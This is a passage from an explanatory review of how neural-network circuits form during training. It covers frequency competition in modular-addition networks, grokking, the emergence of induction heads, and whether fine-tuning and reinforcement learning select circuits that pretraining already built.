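Let D = 2φ − ψ, measured as an angle between 0 and 2π. The misalignment is its shortest distance from zero around the circle, min(D, 2π − D), so it is never more than half a turn. Early in training, each frequency in each neuron follows three equations:

- dα/dt = 2pαβ cos D
- dβ/dt = pα² cos D
- dD/dt = −p(4β + α²/β) sin D

(The paper prints "max" for "min" in the definition of misalignment and a minus sign for the plus in the last equation, but the versions here are the ones that follow from its other equations.)

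Under the first two equations, both magnitudes grow when the misalignment is below 90°, and they grow faster as they get larger. Under the third, the phases move toward alignment, also faster when the magnitudes are larger. If a frequency starts with a misalignment above 90°, its magnitudes shrink until the misalignment falls below 90°, and then they grow.

If the starting phases are random, the 11 misalignments in a neuron average 90°, and the smallest is typically about 15°. The table shows how a frequency develops from each of these two angles, with equal starting magnitudes κ. It gives output magnitudes as multiples of κ and time in units of 1/(pκ).

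| Time | Misalignment, starting at 15° | Magnitude | Misalignment, starting at 90° | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15° | 1.0 | 90° | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 5° | 1.3 | 39° | 1.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.7° | 2.3 | 10° | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.1° | 4.0 | 4° | 2.1 |
| 0.6 | 0° | 19 | 0.8° | 3.3 |

Both frequencies become aligned and grow, but the one that started closer to alignment grows almost six times as large because its rapid growth began sooner. In these equations, no frequency affects any other, although researchers call the process competition.

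Among 11 frequencies, the second-smallest misalignment is typically about 30°, and a frequency that starts there is only 1.5% slower to take off than one that starts at 15°. By these equations, the frequency that starts at 15° would have to grow almost 500-fold before it was ten times as strong as the other. The equations hold only while the weights are small, so one frequency can clearly dominate at this stage only if the starting weights are extremely small.

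Starting magnitudes also affect which frequency wins. A frequency that starts 90° out of alignment takes off as early as a perfectly aligned one if its magnitudes are 21% larger. In ordinary random weights, magnitudes typically vary by about half their average, so they may often determine the winner. The Yale group describe the winner as the frequency with the largest magnitudes and the smallest misalignment, but the same frequency may not have both. Their proof of which frequency wins covers only equal starting magnitudes, where the best-aligned one wins. Their simulations show that larger magnitudes and better alignment both help.

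### What the starting weights fix and what training adds

If the theory holds, someone who knew a neuron's random weights could name its winning frequency before training. That is a stronger forecast than most work on lottery tickets allows, since finding a ticket usually requires a completed training run. Even so, the starting weights fix only part of the circuit:

- Initialization fixes which frequency wins in each neuron, and it gives different neurons different phases.
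- Training brings each neuron's input and output phases into alignment.
- Training also makes the winning frequency so much larger than the other ten that the neuron effectively has only one.

Together these produce a population of neurons whose errors cancel. A single neuron's output contains a term that peaks at the correct answer, plus two unwanted waves that depend on the neuron's phase. If the neurons that share a frequency have evenly spread phases, these waves cancel. Adding up all the frequencies then gives one peak at x + y and false peaks half as high at 2x and 2y. For 5 + 9, the network scores 14 highest, with smaller peaks at 10 and 18. If the weights are large enough, it assigns nearly all the probability to 14.

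The Yale group built networks of 128 neurons by hand to test how much this variety matters. With one frequency the loss was 1.64, with four it was 0.03, and with all 11 it was below 10⁻¹³. When the phases covered only a fifth of the circle, the loss was 4.82, which is worse than the 3.14 a network would get by treating all 23 answers as equally likely.

The variety of frequencies and phases comes from the random initial weights. With 512 neurons, each frequency should dominate in about 47 of them, with phases spread around the circle. With 20 neurons, one or two frequencies would typically not dominate in any. So a large network benefits from many random draws, as the lottery ticket conjecture suggests, but it uses nearly all of them together rather than only the best.

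### How far the theory reaches

The proofs rely on several simplifications. The starting weights are so small that the network gives every answer nearly the same probability, which makes each neuron's gradient depend only on that neuron's own weights. The activation function squares its input, training uses all 529 sums, and its steps are infinitely small. The main experiments also used all the sums, but with ReLU neurons, ordinary starting weights and AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay.

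Some evidence suggests that squaring is a fair substitute for ReLU. After training with ReLU, the network still got every sum right when the researchers replaced ReLU with squaring or the absolute value. With cubing, its accuracy fell to about 4%, which is chance. The network evidently relies on the part of ReLU that treats positive and negative inputs alike, as squaring does. ReLU neurons also keep small amounts of other frequencies, mainly multiples of the winning one, where the theory for squaring predicts none. But *training* with squaring often goes wrong, because a few neurons with well-aligned phases grow so fast that they dominate the output.

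### Which frequencies survive in the whole network

In the Yale network, every frequency becomes dominant in some neurons, so the starting weights determine only which neurons those are. Transformers use only some of the frequencies. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes the same contrast in earlier work, where one-layer networks without attention learned about n/2 frequencies for addition modulo n and one-layer transformers learned far fewer. When a network ends up with only a few frequencies, a new seed changes the circuit, as the moderate form of the constructive view predicts, but not the network's behavior, because every choice of frequencies gives the same answers.

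Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, asked whether the starting weights predict which frequencies survive training. Their network added modulo 59, with a 128-dimensional embedding for each number followed by two layers of 100 neurons. The embedding had 29 possible circles, one for each frequency, and usually three to five survived training. For each of ten random embeddings, they trained 50 networks that differed in their other starting weights and in the sums used for training. The stronger a frequency was in the initial embedding, the more often it survived, with a correlation of 0.85.

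They also changed the starting strengths directly. A frequency made much stronger than the rest survived almost every time, and one made much weaker rarely did. This is good evidence that initial strength *causes* survival. But a strong frequency sometimes died out in the unaltered networks, so the initial embedding alone doesn't determine which frequencies survive.

Predictions for individual frequencies were less impressive. Ding and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict whether a frequency would survive, using its initial strength and how that strength was changing by the fourth training step. The classifier was 83.8% accurate. But if four of the 29 frequencies survive, always predicting that a frequency will not survive is 86% accurate, so the classifier's accuracy is little evidence of predictive skill unless the researchers balanced the two groups.

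In another test, they removed all but one or two frequencies from the initial embedding. When they kept the two that had ended up strongest in an earlier run, the network learned the task using only those two, and faster than before. When they kept two random ones, the network had difficulty learning the task and ended up with at least three circles. The successful pair came from a completed run, so it carries information from training, as a pruning mask does. The runs with random pairs are more informative about construction, because training created circles at frequencies that were absent from the starting embedding.

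The number of frequencies that survive also depends on the training setup. Networks with larger embeddings kept more frequencies. Without weight decay, all the frequencies survived and the network failed to generalize.

### Grokking

Networks that learn modular addition from a limited set of sums often show grokking, the delayed jump from memorizing to generalizing. Judged only by the network's outputs, training appears to have suddenly found the right circuit by chance.

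Nanda and colleagues showed that the circuit forms gradually before the jump. They trained their transformer on 30% of the possible sums and measured its loss in two altered versions, one restricted to the five frequencies it would eventually use and one with those five removed. They found three stages:

1. **Memorization, up to epoch 1,400.** The network learns the training sums, and does so just as well with the five frequencies removed.
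2. **Circuit formation, epochs 1,400 to 9,400.** The network comes to depend on the five frequencies even for sums it has memorized, while its loss on new sums stays high.
3. **Cleanup, epochs 9,400 to 14,000.** Weight decay removes what is left of the memorized solution, and the loss on new sums drops suddenly.

The transformer grokked only with weight decay or another form of regularization. When it was trained on at least 60% of the sums, it generalized immediately.

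The Yale group, which trained its network on 75% of the sums, also found three stages. By the end of the first, memorization, the network answered every training sum correctly, along with any new sum whose reverse it had seen, such as 9 + 5 after 5 + 9. It got all the other sums wrong. Each neuron already had a leading frequency by then, mixed with smaller amounts of the others. In the second stage, the leading frequency kept growing while weight decay shrank the others, and accuracy rose quickly. In the last stage, weight decay slowly removed what was left of the other frequencies.

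The competition among frequencies was therefore well under way while this network was memorizing, whereas the transformer did not yet rely on its final frequencies at that stage. The two setups differ in architecture and in the share of sums used for training, and either could explain the discrepancy. Whether a network groks or learns steadily doesn't seem to affect which features it learns. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) found that both kinds of network end up with the same features but encode them differently.

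Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023), in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, tested whether the delay before generalization is the time training needs to find a winning ticket. They trained a network on addition modulo 67 and made a ticket by magnitude pruning after the network had generalized. This "grokked ticket" learned to answer new sums almost as soon as it had learned the training sums. Full-sized networks with equally small starting weights took much longer, so smaller weights don't explain the speedup.

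The timing of the mask is evidence against the ticket being recognizable from the start. Tickets from masks taken before epoch 25,000 never fully generalized and did only about as well as the full network had at the time of pruning. Standard methods for choosing a mask at initialization did worse than no pruning. The set of large weights also changed fastest as accuracy on new sums was rising. A grokked ticket therefore seems to capture a structure that training has already built.

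Minegishi and colleagues also applied edge-popup to a network that had only memorized its sums, deleting some weights and leaving the rest unchanged. Accuracy on new sums reached 92%. The memorizing network may already have had useful waves mixed with others, as the Yale results suggest, and deleting weights may have removed some of the others. But the network's weights had already been trained, so the result doesn't show that those waves were useful at initialization.

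### In what sense the circuit was there at the start

Nanda and Lieberum (2022), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, favored a lottery ticket explanation of how such circuits form. Nanda's favorite evidence came from Eric Michaud, who projected the untrained embedding onto the directions in which the trained embedding forms a circle and found that the numbers already formed a rough circle. Nanda added that it is hard to tell a lottery ticket present at initialization from one that arises by chance in the first 200 steps of training.

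Michaud's observation suggests that training strengthens a frequency along directions it already occupied. But the circle's presence means very little, because a random embedding of this size would look roughly circular for any frequency along that frequency's own directions, including the frequencies that die out. Since this embedding has at least as many dimensions as there are numbers, some pair of directions arranges the numbers in a perfect circle, and the same is true of any other arrangement, such as a star or a random scatter.

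*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that networks multiply modulo p by using discrete logarithms to turn multiplication into addition. They use only a few frequencies when the waves run over the numbers in order of their discrete logarithms. Researchers had thought that the networks used every frequency, which suggested a messier method than the one for addition. The same random weights can thus be broken down into one set of waves for addition and another for multiplication. The task determines which set matters, and nothing in the weights favors either before training.

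At initialization, the circuit is present in sense (d), as a head start, but not in sense (a), as a working detector. An untrained neuron mixes all its frequencies with mismatched phases, and no part of the network computes a sum. Even the random transformers that do modular addition need trained embeddings to supply the circles. This case fits sense (d) more precisely than any other example so far, because the theory specifies what the head start is and how training amplifies it.

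The head start is also unusually large. With 11 frequencies, the strongest one typically accounts for about 27% of the variation in a neuron's random input weights. The corresponding figure was 1.5% for the best-aligned of 10,000 random units and a feature in 1,000 dimensions. Modular addition has a short list of equally good solutions, each of which is already a sizable part of every random neuron. Recognizing dogs has no such list, so a network's initial weights are likely to be a much poorer guide to how it will learn to do that.

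## Induction heads: how an attention circuit forms

Language models are far more complicated than networks that only do modular addition, but they learn one small circuit that researchers understand well. This circuit, called the induction head, continues patterns that appeared earlier in a text.

### Two heads that continue a pattern

An induction circuit uses two attention heads in different layers. Each head copies information from earlier positions whose keys match its query. Suppose a story has already mentioned the Dursleys, whose name a language model reads as the tokens "D", "urs" and "leys", and the text now ends in "D", "urs".

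1. The **previous-token head**, in the earlier layer, copies each token's identity to the next position. The position of the first "leys" then also holds the information that "urs" came before it.
2. The **induction head**, in a later layer, forms a query at the last "urs" that matches any position preceded by "urs". It attends to the earlier "leys" and makes "leys" more likely to come next.

These steps work for any tokens. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines an induction head by its behavior on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token last time and make that token more likely. This rule can make some predictions worse. On the opening of a Harry Potter novel, models became better at completing "Dursleys" as the circuit formed, but worse at predicting "Potter" after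 "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

### Why neither head helps alone

The induction head needs the information that the previous-token head copies, and no other later part of the network uses that information. It is therefore not obvious why gradient descent would start to form either head before the other exists.

Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, measured this dependence in a language model with 127 million weights. They trained a model on English, copied different sets of its parts into otherwise random networks, and trained those networks on other English text. The table shows the benefit of each set of parts after 30 million words, as a share of the benefit of starting from the whole trained model.

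| Parts copied into the random network | Share of the full benefit |
|---|---|
| First layer only | 14% |
| First layer and four induction heads | 39% |
| First layer and six random heads | 37% |
| First layer and two previous-token heads | 64% |
| First layer and all six circuit heads | 79% |

Induction heads without previous-token heads did barely better than random heads. Previous-token heads helped even without trained induction heads, presumably because training could then build the induction heads quickly.

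Neel Nanda suggested that a random network already contains rough versions of the circuit's parts, which the gradient can strengthen. *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* gives the example of a head that attends equally to all earlier tokens. Such a head gives each position a faint trace of the token before it, mixed with traces of many others. A later head that happened to respond to this trace would lower the loss very slightly, so the gradient would strengthen both heads. Each improvement in one would make the other more useful, so the circuit would grow faster and faster.

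This mechanism needs much less luck than the term "lottery ticket" implies. Heads with small random weights attend almost equally to all earlier tokens, so nearly every head could serve as the rough version. In real text, the first head may also be useful on its own, since the last two words usually predict the next one better than the last word alone does. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *What Should Data Teach?* that the previous-token step becomes usable before the matching step, which is consistent with training building the circuit one part at a time.

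### An abrupt start

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text, by how much lower its loss was on the 500th token than on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th. Induction heads appeared in the same window, along with a visible bump in the loss curve. One-layer models, which cannot contain the circuit, showed none of these changes.

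The researchers then changed the architecture so that each key could mix the current token's key with the previous token's, which removes the need for a separate previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models also developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier. Building the first half of the circuit therefore seems to account for some of the delay before in-context learning appears.

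Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated nearly all their in-context learning. The evidence for large models is only correlational, and for some of them it comes from about 15 snapshots across the whole training run.

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) tested whether induction heads form suddenly because of a sudden change in the training data, such as a batch of unusually helpful text. It estimated how much each training example contributed to the heads and found that the influential examples were spread evenly through training. Examples from well before or after the heads formed also worked when the researchers moved them into the window where the heads form, and the heads kept developing even when they masked 95% of the examples in that window. The suddenness must therefore come mostly from how the parts of the circuit interact.

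### Holding parts of the circuit fixed

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, tested this by supplying some parts of the circuit from the first training step and watching the rest develop. Their two-layer transformers saw two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, then one of the characters again, and had to give its label. Labels changed from one sequence to the next, so the transformers could not memorize them. They spent a long time guessing between the two labels they had just seen, then their accuracy quickly rose to 99.99%.

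Supplying only the previous-token attention pattern made little difference. When the researchers supplied everything the first layer does, the sudden change took about 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000. When they supplied the whole matching operation, the loss fell smoothly instead of abruptly. They concluded that three parts have to develop together: copying the previous token forward, matching the query to the right key, and copying the label to the output. Earlier explanations had mostly left out the third.

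A simplified version of their toy model shows why three gradual processes can look like one sudden event. Let a, b and c be the strengths of the three parts, and let the loss be ½(1 − abc)², which is zero when the product is 1. Gradient descent raises a at the rate bc(1 − abc), and raises b and c at the corresponding rates. If all three start at zero, they stay there. If they start at 0.01, they take about 100 units of time to reach 0.9. The product stays below 0.001 for the first 90 units, so almost all the improvement in the loss comes in the last ten. With one part fixed at 1, the other two take only 5.3 units to reach 0.9, and with two parts fixed at 1, the third takes 2.3.

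Starting at 0.02 instead of 0.01 halves the time until the circuit appears. Small differences in the random weights can therefore greatly change when a circuit appears, even though the finished circuit is nearly a million times as strong as the product at the start.

The same study gives some evidence of a race between heads. From one random initialization, each of the eight heads in the second layer could learn the task with the other seven switched off, though more slowly than the full network. The head that learned fastest alone was also the strongest when all eight trained together. With eight heads, that would happen by chance one time in eight, and the rest of the order did not match. The second-strongest head in the full network was among the slowest alone, perhaps because the strongest head sped up its learning when they trained together. Removing the strongest head from the trained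 network lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, because the other heads together could perform its function.

### Circuits that share parts while competing

In the 2024 experiments, only induction could solve the task. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues gave each character a fixed label throughout training, so that networks could also memorize the labels. The networks learned induction first, then replaced it over tens of millions of sequences with a hybrid strategy, in which they recalled the character's usual label, found that label in the sequence, and copied it.

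Both strategies used the same second-layer heads with little change. They competed for the first layer, where heads that had attended to the previous token switched to attending to their own position.

The shared part helped induction get started. Networks trained on data that only induction could solve made very slow progress, but they learned quickly when given second-layer weights from a network that had already switched to the hybrid strategy. Those weights might have kept some trace of the earlier induction phase, so the researchers also took weights from a run in which only the hybrid strategy could work. These helped too, but only if taken between about 10 and 32 million sequences into that run. Once a network had fully learned the hybrid strategy, it no longer developed induction, even on data that allowed both strategies.

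Some of the weights that helped induction start had therefore been trained, which counts against the idea that an adequate version of them existed at initialization. How well induction did also depended on how far its rival strategy had developed, which could not be measured by examining the induction circuit alone. The data influenced which strategy lasted. Induction remained dominant when the earlier character was the identical image rather than another drawing of the same character.

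### Training confined to four directions

A theory by Musat and colleagues explains why networks with different random weights tend to build the same kind of circuit. Some tasks, such as "repeat whatever followed this token last time", stay the same when the tokens are renamed. On these tasks, the average gradient cannot treat any token differently from the others, and a similar argument applies to positions. The gradient can therefore only strengthen or weaken a few general operations, such as attending to the previous position.

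For a transformer with two layers and one head in each, there are 28 of these operations:

- The first head can compare positions or tokens in four ways: same token, associated token, same position or previous position.
- The second head can make the same four comparisons, but its query and its key can each use either the original input or what the first head wrote. That gives 4 × 2 × 2 = 16.
- The output layer can produce a token or its associate from any of four combinations of earlier steps, which gives eight.

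Musat and colleagues proved that if a network's weights consist only of these operations, they stay that way throughout training. They call the set of such weights an invariant manifold. The proof uses the average gradient over all possible data, assumes that all token and position embeddings are at right angles to each other, and holds fixed the matrices that determine what each head copies. It doesn't show that ordinary random weights must move toward the manifold, although they did in the experiments.

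Only four of the 28 operations grew much. Three form the induction circuit. They attend to the previous position, match the current token with what the first head wrote, and output the token found. The fourth outputs a memorized associate of the current token. When the researchers forced the weights back onto the directions for these four operations after every training step, the network learned much as an unrestricted one did. They conclude that the induction head is a winning ticket.

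But this ticket is very different from Frankle and Carbin's. Its four directions are the same for every random draw of the attention weights, because they come from the structure of the task and the embeddings. The draw sets only their starting strengths, which are usually tiny. In a matrix with 128 rows and columns, the typical cosine similarity between random weights and any given direction is 1/128, so that direction accounts for about 0.006% of the weights' variation. Like a pruning mask, however, the choice of these four directions uses information from a completed run, because the researchers picked them by seeing which of the 28 grew during training.

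The result is better evidence that the task determines what kind of circuit forms. The starting weights give a very small head start in each direction, and training builds almost all of the circuit's final strength.

### Three possible circuits in one network

A network with three layers and one head in each can build an induction circuit from layers 1 and 2, layers 1 and 3, or layers 2 and 3. All three circuits solve the task. In experiments by Musat and colleagues, the starting weights determined which one the network learned, and for some pairs of circuits, a tiny change in those weights switched the result from one to the other.

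A circuit's success sometimes depended on the starting strength of another circuit's parts. The researchers varied the starting strengths of the matching steps in the 1–2 and 2–3 circuits. The 2–3 circuit tended to win when its own matching step started strong, as one might expect. But the 1–3 circuit did better when the 1–2 circuit's matching step started strong, although the 1–3 circuit doesn't use that step. The 1–2 circuit needed both matching steps to start strong.

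They attribute this to which circuits can develop together. The 1–2 and 1–3 circuits both use layer 1 as the previous-token head, so they can develop together, and the boundary between them is gradual. The 2–3 circuit must use layer 2 as the previous-token head, which conflicts with both other circuits and makes its boundaries sharp. A strong start for the 2–3 circuit seems to suppress the 1–3 circuit, which allows the 1–2 circuit to become dominant. This explanation fits the training curves, but the theorem does not prove it.

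The outcome fits the idea of selection better than most results in larger networks do, since the starting weights decide among candidates that anyone can list in advance. It does not fit the simple lottery in which each ticket has a fixed quality and the best one wins. Someone who scored each circuit only by its own starting weights would often name the wrong winner. (Frequencies that compete within a neuron, by contrast, don't affect one another in the equations for modular addition.)

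### How the data change the timing

Memorized associations usually form before induction, and they slow it down by removing the errors that induction would otherwise correct. If "Turing" nearly always follows "Alan", a model can learn that pair and has little left to gain from looking back through the text. Musat and colleagues proved that, once memorization is complete and the vocabulary is large, the gradient for induction shrinks to a fraction

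r + (1 − r)v

of what it would be without memorization. Here r is the share of rare tokens, which the model has no chance to memorize, and v is how often a common token has something other than its usual partner after it. If r is 10% and v is 20%, the fraction is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. With 2% and 5%, it is only about 0.07.

Repetition makes the induction circuit easier to find. If the relevant pair appears b times in a long text, the gradient for induction is about b times as large. With the same amount of repetition, longer texts slow learning. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, an earlier version of this work, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) showed that the time until an induction head appears in a simplified model grows with the square of the text's length.

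In the 2024 experiments with handwritten characters, adding more kinds of characters delayed the matching part of the circuit, and adding more labels delayed the copying part. Either delay alone held back the whole circuit.

The same factors matter in language modeling. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) found that a simple equation using only batch size and text length predicts when induction heads form, whatever the model's size. Whether they form at all depends strongly on how often pairs of tokens recur and how reliably the second follows the first.

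The order of the data can also speed up training. Chen and colleagues began training a model of about 1.5 billion weights with 1.2 billion tokens chosen to develop the matching step. After 82 billion tokens, it matched an ordinary run trained on 100 billion. In a separate comparison, examples chosen for their influence while the circuit was forming worked better than those chosen for their influence at the end of training. If training only uncovered a finished circuit, it is not obvious why the examples that help build it would differ from those that suit the finished version.

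### What recurs across checkpoints and sizes

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) followed several circuits in the Pythia language models over 300 billion tokens of training, mostly in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. In most of these models, induction heads appeared soon after about 2 billion tokens.

One task was to supply the name that ends a sentence about two people. If John and Mary visit a store and John then gives a drink to someone, the answer should be "Mary". Models do this partly with name-mover heads, which copy the correct name to the output. Those heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens, during or just before the models' improvement at the task. Models with between 410 million and 2.8 billion weights learned the task fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion were slower. If large models learned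 mainly because they had more lottery tickets to choose from, one might expect them to find a circuit like this earlier.

Individual heads gained and lost functions during training. In the model with 160 million weights, one head became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped acting as one at 30 billion. Another head, which continued sequences such as the days of the week, lost that function late in training, just as a head in a different layer became better at it. But the method for completing the sentences stayed much the same throughout. Name movers and a second group of heads, which lower the probability of the wrong name, together accounted for more than 70% of the measured effect on the output.

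Models of different sizes also used similar methods, though the 160-million-weight model lacked one type of head that the larger ones used. The tasks are simple enough for even small models to learn, and all the models come from one family with the same training data. Tigges and colleagues think harder tasks could allow a wider range of solutions.

### The type of circuit and its location

Training could have given a network a different type of circuit, such as memorization instead of induction, or the same type in different heads. Fittschen and colleagues' experiments provide good evidence on both possibilities.

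Their models formed induction heads when trained on English, or on English with every word replaced by its part of speech. Models with the same architecture formed none when trained on sequences of nested and crossing brackets. When the researchers then trained the bracket models on English, induction heads did appear, but no earlier than in a model that started from random weights. So the data largely determine whether this type of circuit forms.

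To see what determines where induction heads form, they trained three models that started with identical random weights in every layer between input and output. The runs differed in their embeddings, the order of the data and how they split text into tokens. Across the three runs, 12 of the 144 heads became induction heads, and no head did so in more than one run. Random placement would produce about the same result, since two runs with four induction heads each would share only 0.1 heads on average. When the three runs instead started from layers trained on English, the induction heads appeared in nearly the same places each time.

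This seems to conflict with the three-layer experiments, where the starting weights determined which circuit won. The embeddings may explain the difference. How well a head's random weights are suited to matching tokens depends on how the embeddings represent those tokens, so the same weights would have a different initial advantage with new embeddings. The order of the data also changed, so the experiment doesn't show how much each factor contributed. It does show that nobody could have located the future induction heads by inspecting those random layers alone.

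If the data determine which type of circuit forms, a lucky initialization does not explain why the induction circuit exists. Every network trained on suitable text would need to start with a winning ticket for induction, so having one would not be a matter of luck. The strong form of the constructive view predicts that the circuit forms without such luck. Chance could still determine where it forms, with training selecting among interchangeable heads. Knowing which head had the initial advantage would help researchers find the circuit but would not tell them anything new about what the model will do.

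A selection account has more to explain when the data allow several types of circuit. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that, near the point where an ability first appears, models with different seeds fall into groups that generalize differently. These groups correspond to different low-loss regions and internal mechanisms. Data order may account for some of these differences.

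*PolyPythias* (2025) trained ordinary language models of five sizes with ten seeds each and found that performance, internal representations and training dynamics were largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. But stable averages don't guarantee that every seed produces the same type of circuit. The networks Qin and colleagues trained to form questions all scored perfectly on ordinary test sentences, including those that had learned the wrong rule.

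## Whether fine-tuning selects from what pretraining built

Most of the networks discussed so far started from random weights. Language models usually also go through a second stage, fine-tuning, which starts from the weights of a base model pretrained on a very large amount of text. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and training makes the ones that score well more likely. A base model already has working circuits, such as induction heads, so fine-tuning may have existing circuits to select from.

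### Which weights reinforcement learning changes

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning. Depending on the model, 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights had not changed. Supervised fine-tuning usually left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The changes were spread fairly evenly over the layers, except that the normalization layers hardly changed.

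Mukherjee and colleagues then reset the model to its pretrained weights and repeated the training, using a mask to update only the weights that had changed in the first run. The other weights were kept at their pretrained values, not deleted. With one training algorithm, 94.0% of all the weights ended within 0.00001 of their values in the full run, and with another, 90.5% did. The restricted models scored as well as the fully trained ones or slightly better. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that this goes beyond the lottery ticket hypothesis, because the subnetwork reaches nearly the same weights and not just the same accuracy.

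The agreement figures overstate how closely the two runs match. Weights outside the mask agree automatically, since neither run changed them. In the experiment with 90.5% agreement, these were about 80% of all weights, so only about half of the weights that could change reached the same value. All the weights agreed within a tolerance of 0.0001, but that is a loose standard when a typical training step moves a weight by a few millionths or less.

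Rounding also accounts for much of the apparent sparsity. Most of these models use bfloat16, a number format that rounds away changes smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight's size. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of weights have a nonzero gradient at every step. At a learning rate of 0.000003, each step moves a weight by about that much, so any weight larger than about 0.0008 usually looks unchanged. When Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, repeated their training in a more precise format, the models performed identically and the sparsity disappeared.

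The visible changes still do not fall at random. Mukherjee and colleagues found that two runs with different seeds shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with 37% expected by chance. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, found a similar overlap among five runs from one starting model, although the runs used different data and algorithms. The overlap vanished when they rotated the weight matrices without changing the model's function. So the location of the changes depends on how the pretrained weights happen to be arranged, and rather little on the task. If each run were picking out a circuit for its own task, one would expect the location to depend more on the task.

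Rounding may also explain some of the overlap, because a small change is less likely to be rounded away when the weight is small, and every run starts with the same small weights. Zhu and colleagues doubt that rounding explains all of the overlap, since the training software keeps its running totals in a more precise format.

### Random subsets of weights

In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning depends on a particular subnetwork by training only weights chosen at random beforehand, which should work badly if it does. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights to solve mathematics problems or sort names. With 20 different masks, each selecting 1% of the weights for training, nearly every run matched or beat full training, even though any two masks had almost no weights in common.

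A random 1% mask contains only about 1% of any given subnetwork, so no particular subnetwork can be necessary for these tasks. The mask that Mukherjee and colleagues recovered from a completed run was sufficient, but an enormous number of others probably would have been too. The number of trainable weights seems to matter much more than which ones they are. Performance stayed close to full training with as few as about 0.05% of the weights trainable, but fell sharply at 0.01%.

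Adewuyi and colleagues explain this by arguing that only a few combinations of weight changes affect the model's behavior much, and that each involves nearly all the weights. Suppose a million weights all affect an output equally, and the output needs to rise slightly. Moving every weight a tiny amount would work, and so would moving a random 1% of them 100 times as far. In the experiments, the learning rate for the 1% masks was 100 times the rate for full training.

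However, the theory does not predict where performance breaks down. In the smaller model, about 44 directions accounted for nearly all the measured sensitivity, yet training failed with about 49,000 free weights. The runs were also short, mostly 100 steps, and runs with random masks collapsed more often than full training did. Random subsets may not suffice for longer training or for a task that requires a lot of new knowledge.

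### What happens to the circuits

The number of changed weights is weak evidence of whether the model computes its answers differently. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash et al., 2024) compared how a Llama model and several fine-tuned versions of it keep track of which object is in which box. All of them used largely the same circuit, and the fine-tuned models did better mainly because they handled positional information better.

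Jain and colleagues reached a related conclusion in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023). In their controlled experiments, fine-tuning that seemed to remove an ability usually left it in place under a thin "wrapper" of new behavior. A little further training on a related task brought the ability back. Both results are good evidence of selection, since the circuit existed before fine-tuning and remained afterward.

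Fine-tuning can also reorganize circuits. In *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Kong, Lee and Jo (2026) studied versions of Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-2-7B that developers had converted from predicting the next token to filling in masked tokens anywhere in a text. For each task, Kong and colleagues listed the 1,000 connections that contributed most to the right answer before and after conversion. The table gives the approximate number of connections the two lists share, calculated from the published overlaps, and the average layer where the important computation takes place.

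| Task | Shared, Qwen | Shared, LLaMA | Average layer, Qwen | Average layer, LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying the right name | 320 | 160 | 17.5 → 20.4 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Giving a later year | 450 | 100 | 18.7 → 14.4 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Reaching a target number by arithmetic | 16 | 60 | 16.5 → 4.8 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Filling a gap in a text | 370 | 35 | 13.7 → 3.8 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

A model can do the first two tasks using only the preceding text, while the last two depend on the whole sequence. Kong and colleagues conclude that conversion largely preserves the old circuits for the first kind of task and reorganizes them for the second. The shift toward earlier layers supports this quite well, but the overlaps are weaker evidence, because the Qwen model kept more connections for filling a gap than for supplying a name, and even the "preserved" circuits lost more than half of their top connections.

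Conversion is a more drastic change than ordinary fine-tuning because it alters the objective, the data and the way the model generates text. The comparison also covers only examples that both versions got right. Still, the results show that further training does not necessarily preserve a pretrained model's circuits.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

The most active dispute is about whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards teaches a model new ways to reason or only makes it use existing ones more often. In this kind of training, a program checks each final answer.

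Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) addressed this question in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 1%, that chance rises to 92% over 256 attempts.

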